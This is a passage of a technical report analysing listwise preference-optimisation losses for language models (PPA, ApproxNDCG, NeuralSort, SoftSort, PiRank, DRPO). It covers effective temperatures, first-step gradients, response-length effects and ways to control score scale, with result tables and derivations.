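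The 2024 version of the study, where Zhao and colleagues call the method OPO, repeats part of the sweep on Mistral-7B.

| Loss | Judge | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | pair judge | 83.13 | 84.98 | 73.17 |
| PPA | AlpacaEval | 81.07 | 87.54 | 84.51 |
| DPO, all pairs | pair judge | 79.22 | 85.34 | 72.66 |
| DPO, all pairs | AlpacaEval | 77.65 | 82.79 | 82.44 |
| ApproxNDCG | pair judge | 76.12 | 82.04 | not given |
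| ApproxNDCG | AlpacaEval | 82.50 | 85.80 | not given |

The best effective temperature for PPA is now 20 nats. DPO also performs best at the same smaller $\beta$, so the shift probably has little to do with sorting. With the pair judge, PPA leads DPO by 3.9 points at $\beta = 0.1$ but trails it by 0.4 at $\beta = 0.05$, so fixing $\beta$ at 0.1 for every method would have made PPA look much better than it is.

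Removing Sinkhorn scaling hurts PPA about equally at both temperatures tested on Qwen. Without it, the win rate is 57.3% at 10 nats and 57.5% at 20 nats.

### The first step

At the start of training, every $\ell_j$ is zero and every list is tied. In NeuralSort with Sinkhorn scaling, the entries of the soft matrix close to a tie are approximately

$$P_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left[1 + \frac{(K + 1 - 2i)(s_j - \bar s)}{\tau}\right]$$

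where $\bar s$ is the list's average score. Multiplying by the discounts and gains gives a surrogate that is linear in the scores. The first gradient then has the same form as in ApproxNDCG (derived here):

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{surrogate}}{\partial \ell_m} = \frac{c}{\tau/\beta} \cdot \frac{G_m - \bar G}{\text{IDCG}}$$

with $\bar G$ for the list's average gain. If A, B, C and D from the running example were tied, the pushes on them would be in the proportions 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The comparison is always with the rest of the list, so some responses get pushed down even if all of them are good.

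Fast Soft Sort gives the same pattern when its soft ranks are used in the discount. Only the constant $c$ depends on the method and the length of the list (values calculated for this report).

| Relaxation | c, two responses | c, eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxNDCG | 0.165 | 0.087 |
| Fast Soft Sort | 0.330 | 0.043 |
| NeuralSort | 0.185 | 0.844 |
| SoftSort | 0 | 0 |

With two responses, NeuralSort and ApproxNDCG are almost equally sensitive to the scores. With eight, NeuralSort is 9.7 times as sensitive at the same temperature, because it multiplies the scores by up to $K - 1$ before applying the softmax.

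The effective temperature changes only the size of this first gradient. AdamW largely cancels differences in size, so runs at 2 nats and at 100 nats begin with updates in nearly the same direction. The runs start to differ later, when the gaps become large enough for the surrogate to be noticeably nonlinear.

Every list in the dataset starts with tied scores, and automatic differentiation takes the slope of SoftSort's distances $|s_{(i)} - s_j|$ to be zero at a tie. SoftSort's first gradient is therefore zero, and the loss alone would never change the model. Squaring the distances doesn't help, because their slope is also zero at a tie.

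In practice, something like rounding differences between the two copies of the model will probably break the ties. The resulting order is arbitrary, and SoftSort's gradient depends on it. For eight responses with almost equal scores, the derivative with respect to a response's score is proportional to $G - \bar G$ times a factor that depends on the response's rank. Averaged over the possible orders of the other seven, the factor is −1.95 at the top and +3.32 at the bottom (derived here). Training therefore lowers a good response's score if rounding puts it first and raises it if rounding puts it last.

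The average of this factor over all eight ranks is +0.97, so across many prompts the errors should partly cancel and the model should start to move in the right direction. But the first updates would be much noisier than with NeuralSort or ApproxNDCG. Training briefly with DPO before switching to SoftSort could avoid the problem.

### Why the best temperatures look so different

For ApproxNDCG, Zhao and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 25 and tried six values of $\beta$ on Qwen. The last column gives our calculation of the gap at which a pair's gradient falls to half its peak.

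| β | Effective temperature | Pair judge | ArmoRM | Gap at half the peak gradient (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 55.56 | 50.76 | 7.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 58.66 | 54.34 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 61.46 | 58.59 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 60.04 | 57.27 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 58.71 | 57.39 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 56.61 | 56.00 | 0.07 |

ApproxNDCG works best at 0.4 nats, a temperature 25 times lower than PPA's best setting. Much of this difference may come from NeuralSort's greater sensitivity on lists of eight. When the scores are close together, multiplying ApproxNDCG's temperature by 9.7 gives the equivalent PPA temperature, so 0.4 nats corresponds to 3.9 nats and the settings on either side correspond to 1.9 and 7.8. PPA's optimum lies between 2 and 20 nats or slightly higher, so the two methods may work best with about the same amount of smoothing.

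When scores are nearly tied, ApproxNDCG at 0.8 nats should behave like PPA at 7.8 nats, but it trails PPA at 10 nats by 5.6 points. One possible reason is that ApproxNDCG tends to push a better response below a slightly worse one once the scores have separated.

ApproxNDCG and PPA can be compared more directly on lists of two, where both depend on the same sigmoid of the score gap, although they apply the discount differently. Zhao and colleagues give results for these lists at two values of $\beta$. In order of effective temperature, the pair-judge win rates are 59.7% at 0.4 nats and 61.6% at 0.8 for ApproxNDCG, then 61.9% at 10 and 58.7% at 20 for PPA. The four results fit a single curve with a broad peak somewhere between about 0.8 and 10 nats, though the differences are not much larger than the noise.

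All these conversions assume that $\alpha$ is a steepness, as in the printed formula. The paper's remarks about $\alpha$ contradict that formula, but they would be true if the code divided by $\alpha$ instead of multiplying by it. The effective temperatures in the sweep would then run from 25 to 2,500 nats.

The results support the formula. At such high temperatures, the six runs should have produced similar models, because the gradient would keep its first-step direction for most of training and AdamW would remove most of the difference in gradient size between runs. But the win rate peaks at $\beta = 0.1$ and falls by about five points or more at both ends. The NeuralSort code printed in the paper also matches its formula and does not rescale the scores. Still, it would be safer to check the released code before relying on the 0.4 figure.

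### Gaps grow and the surrogate sharpens

A calculation for one correctly ordered pair under plain gradient descent shows how quickly a surrogate with a fixed $\tau$ sharpens during training. Let $g$ be the gap in nats, $T = \tau/\beta$ and $z = g/T$. If the gap grows at a rate $k\,\sigma'(z)/T$ from a tie, then after time $t$ (derived here)

$$2z + 2\sinh z = \frac{kt}{T^2}, \qquad \text{so for large } t, \quad g \approx T \ln \frac{kt}{T^2}$$

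The gap eventually grows only logarithmically with training time, and the temperature sets the scale of that growth. At $kt = 1{,}000$, the gap is 11 nats for $T = 2$ and 19 nats for $T = 10$. After a hundred times as much training, the gaps are 20 and 69 nats. The lower temperature therefore limits how far the model moves, even though the loss doesn't penalise movement. Late in training, DPO follows the same approximation for a correctly ordered pair, with $T = 1/\beta$, which may be why $\beta$ affects both losses so similarly.

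If the gradients from all lists fade together, AdamW scales the updates back up. Fading then mainly shifts the weight towards lists whose scores are still close, including lists of nearly equal responses whose order matters little.

The sharpness of PPA's surrogate depends on how wide the gaps grew, which Zhao and colleagues do not report. The poor result without Sinkhorn scaling is indirect evidence that neighbouring responses were probably less than about 7 nats apart for a large part of training, because the unscaled loss pushes the best response down only in that range. Plotting the standard deviation of $\ell$ within each list would show the spread directly and take almost no extra work.

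### Long responses have wider gaps

The same change per token adds up to a larger $\ell$ for a longer response. At PPA's best temperature for Qwen, a gap of 17.6 nats halves the gradient on a pair. That gap is a relative change in probability by a factor of more than 40 million, but spread over 200 tokens it is 0.088 nats per token, which makes each token about 9% more likely. At ApproxNDCG's best setting, the corresponding change is about 0.35% per token (worked here).

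Responses in the same list can differ greatly in length. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, eight answers to a question about card tricks range from 12 words to about 165. Suppose training makes the model slightly more confident in general and adds 0.05 nats to every word's log-probability. The longest answer's $\ell$ rises by about 8.3 nats and the shortest answer's by 0.6, so the difference between them shifts by 7.7 nats regardless of their quality.

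At an effective temperature of 10 nats, this gap moves the soft comparison from 0.5 to 0.68, and the loss can still correct the order. At 0.4 nats, the comparison is almost exactly 1 and its gradient is practically zero, so if the shorter answer is the better one, the pair stays in the wrong order. Low effective temperatures are therefore especially risky for lists with mixed lengths.

Response length also makes $\beta$ hard to compare across methods. If two responses of about 200 tokens differ by 0.05 nats per token, their DPO scores differ by 1 when $\beta = 0.1$. A length-normalised score would need a multiplier of 20 to produce the same gap. SimPO's $\beta$ multiplies a length-normalised score. A value that suits SimPO would therefore make DPO's loss extremely sharp, and DPO's usual values would leave SimPO's loss almost linear.

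### DRPO changes the score as well as the loss

Zhou and colleagues replace the reference-relative score because it can be high even when the model gives a preferred response a low probability. Their Adaptive Rank Policy Score is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|y_j|} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x) + m\,q_j - \lambda V_{q_j}$$

The first term is the length-normalised score. Here $q_j$ is the response's place in the list, from 0 for the best to 7 for the worst, presumably according to the labels. The margin $m$ is a positive constant, and $V_q$ is a running average of the length-normalised scores of past responses in place $q$. (The paper writes $\tau$ for $m$ and $\beta$ for $\lambda$, which have other meanings here.)

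The margin raises the scores of worse responses, so a better response has to lead by some distance for the order to count as correct in the loss. With the default $\lambda = 1$, the running average also removes the usual lead of the better responses. Once the running average has caught up with the current scores, the average score in place $q$ is close to $mq$, so the worst of eight responses is about $7m$ ahead of the best on average.

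The table shows how changing the score affected the results for several losses. Each figure is the percentage of prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's preferred one.

| Loss | 0.5B, reference-relative | 0.5B, DRPO's score | 1.8B, reference-relative | 1.8B, DRPO's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, two responses | 28.68 | 31.80 | 49.26 | 50.43 |
| PiRank | 26.08 | 42.35 | 50.71 | 66.56 |
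| Fast Soft Sort | 37.58 | 40.69 | 61.90 | 66.14 |
| Sorting network, cross-entropy | 28.97 | 33.06 | 49.39 | not given |
| Sorting network, diffNDCG | 38.30 | 42.80 | not given | 69.08 |

Every loss improves with the new score, but most gains are between 1 and 5 points, and the stated uncertainties of the GPT-4 results are often as large. PiRank gains 16 points on both models. PiRank, Fast Soft Sort and diffNDCG now finish within about three points of one another, so the choice of relaxation matters much less.

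The experiment can't establish that length normalisation fixed PiRank's temperature, because the new score also drops the reference model, adds a margin and subtracts a running average. The scale changes too. If two 100-token responses move 10 nats apart, the reference-relative gap at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1, while the length-normalised gap is 0.1. If PiRank's unreported temperature stayed the same, its surrogate would be ten times as smooth.

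The margin alone could explain much of PiRank's gain. When eight scores are close, the missing Sinkhorn scaling makes PiRank push a good response down if it has the highest score, but push it up nearly twice as strongly if it has the lowest (calculated for this report). A margin that is small compared with the temperature moves the best response to the bottom of the list, where PiRank pushes it up strongly. PiRank also pushes up the worst response, which is now at the top, but less strongly. A margin that is large compared with the temperature separates the scores, which brings the column sums close to one and removes the problem.

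Sinkhorn scaling would be a more direct fix. Zhou and colleagues' ablation replaces the entire score at once, so it cannot show which part helps. Finding out would require training PiRank with the length-normalised score alone and with margins added to the reference-relative score, using a separate temperature for each. The small gain for DPO, which involves no sorting, suggests that part of the benefit is unrelated to the relaxation.

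### Ways to control the scale

The developer can keep the reference model if they divide each $\ell_j$ by the response's length. The scores still start equal, but a uniform change per token no longer separates long responses from short ones. The effective temperature is then in nats per token, so PPA's 10 nats becomes 0.05 nats per token for responses of 200 tokens. However, the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels after division by different lengths, so the scores can no longer be interpreted as rewards. The scores of very short responses also become noisier, because one unusual word can dominate the average.

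If the developer also drops the reference model, the scores are average log-probabilities, which already differ between responses before training. The first gradient therefore depends on how large those differences are relative to $\tau$. The developer can measure them on the training lists before the first step and set the temperature accordingly.

Another remedy is to standardise the scores in each list, as Cuturi and colleagues do. Changing $\beta$ or widening all the gaps in proportion then has no effect on the surrogate. But standardising fails while the scores are tied, and calculations for this report show two more problems once the ties break. In a list of two, the standardised scores are always +1 and −1, so the loss becomes a step function again and has no gradient. In a list of eight, if one response scores far above the rest, its standardised score is about 2.65 and the other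 seven are all near −0.38, so their order barely affects the surrogate.

A safer way to standardise the scores would be to estimate their typical spread over many prompts, treat that estimate as a constant when computing the gradient, and set a minimum of a few nats. The temperature would then be fixed at first and rise later as the gaps between scores grow. This keeps the gradient from vanishing, but it also stops the temperature from restraining the model's movement as a fixed one does, so the developer would need to stop training early or add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report a test of standardised scores or a scheduled temperature.

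Letting the optimiser learn $\tau$ together with the model is a poor idea. For a pair in the right order, lowering $\tau$ always improves the surrogate without changing the probability of any response. Once most pairs are in the right order, the optimiser would therefore lower $\tau$ until the gradients vanished. A developer can avoid this by choosing $\tau$ based on held-out measures such as win rate or true NDCG, which changing $\tau$ alone cannot improve.
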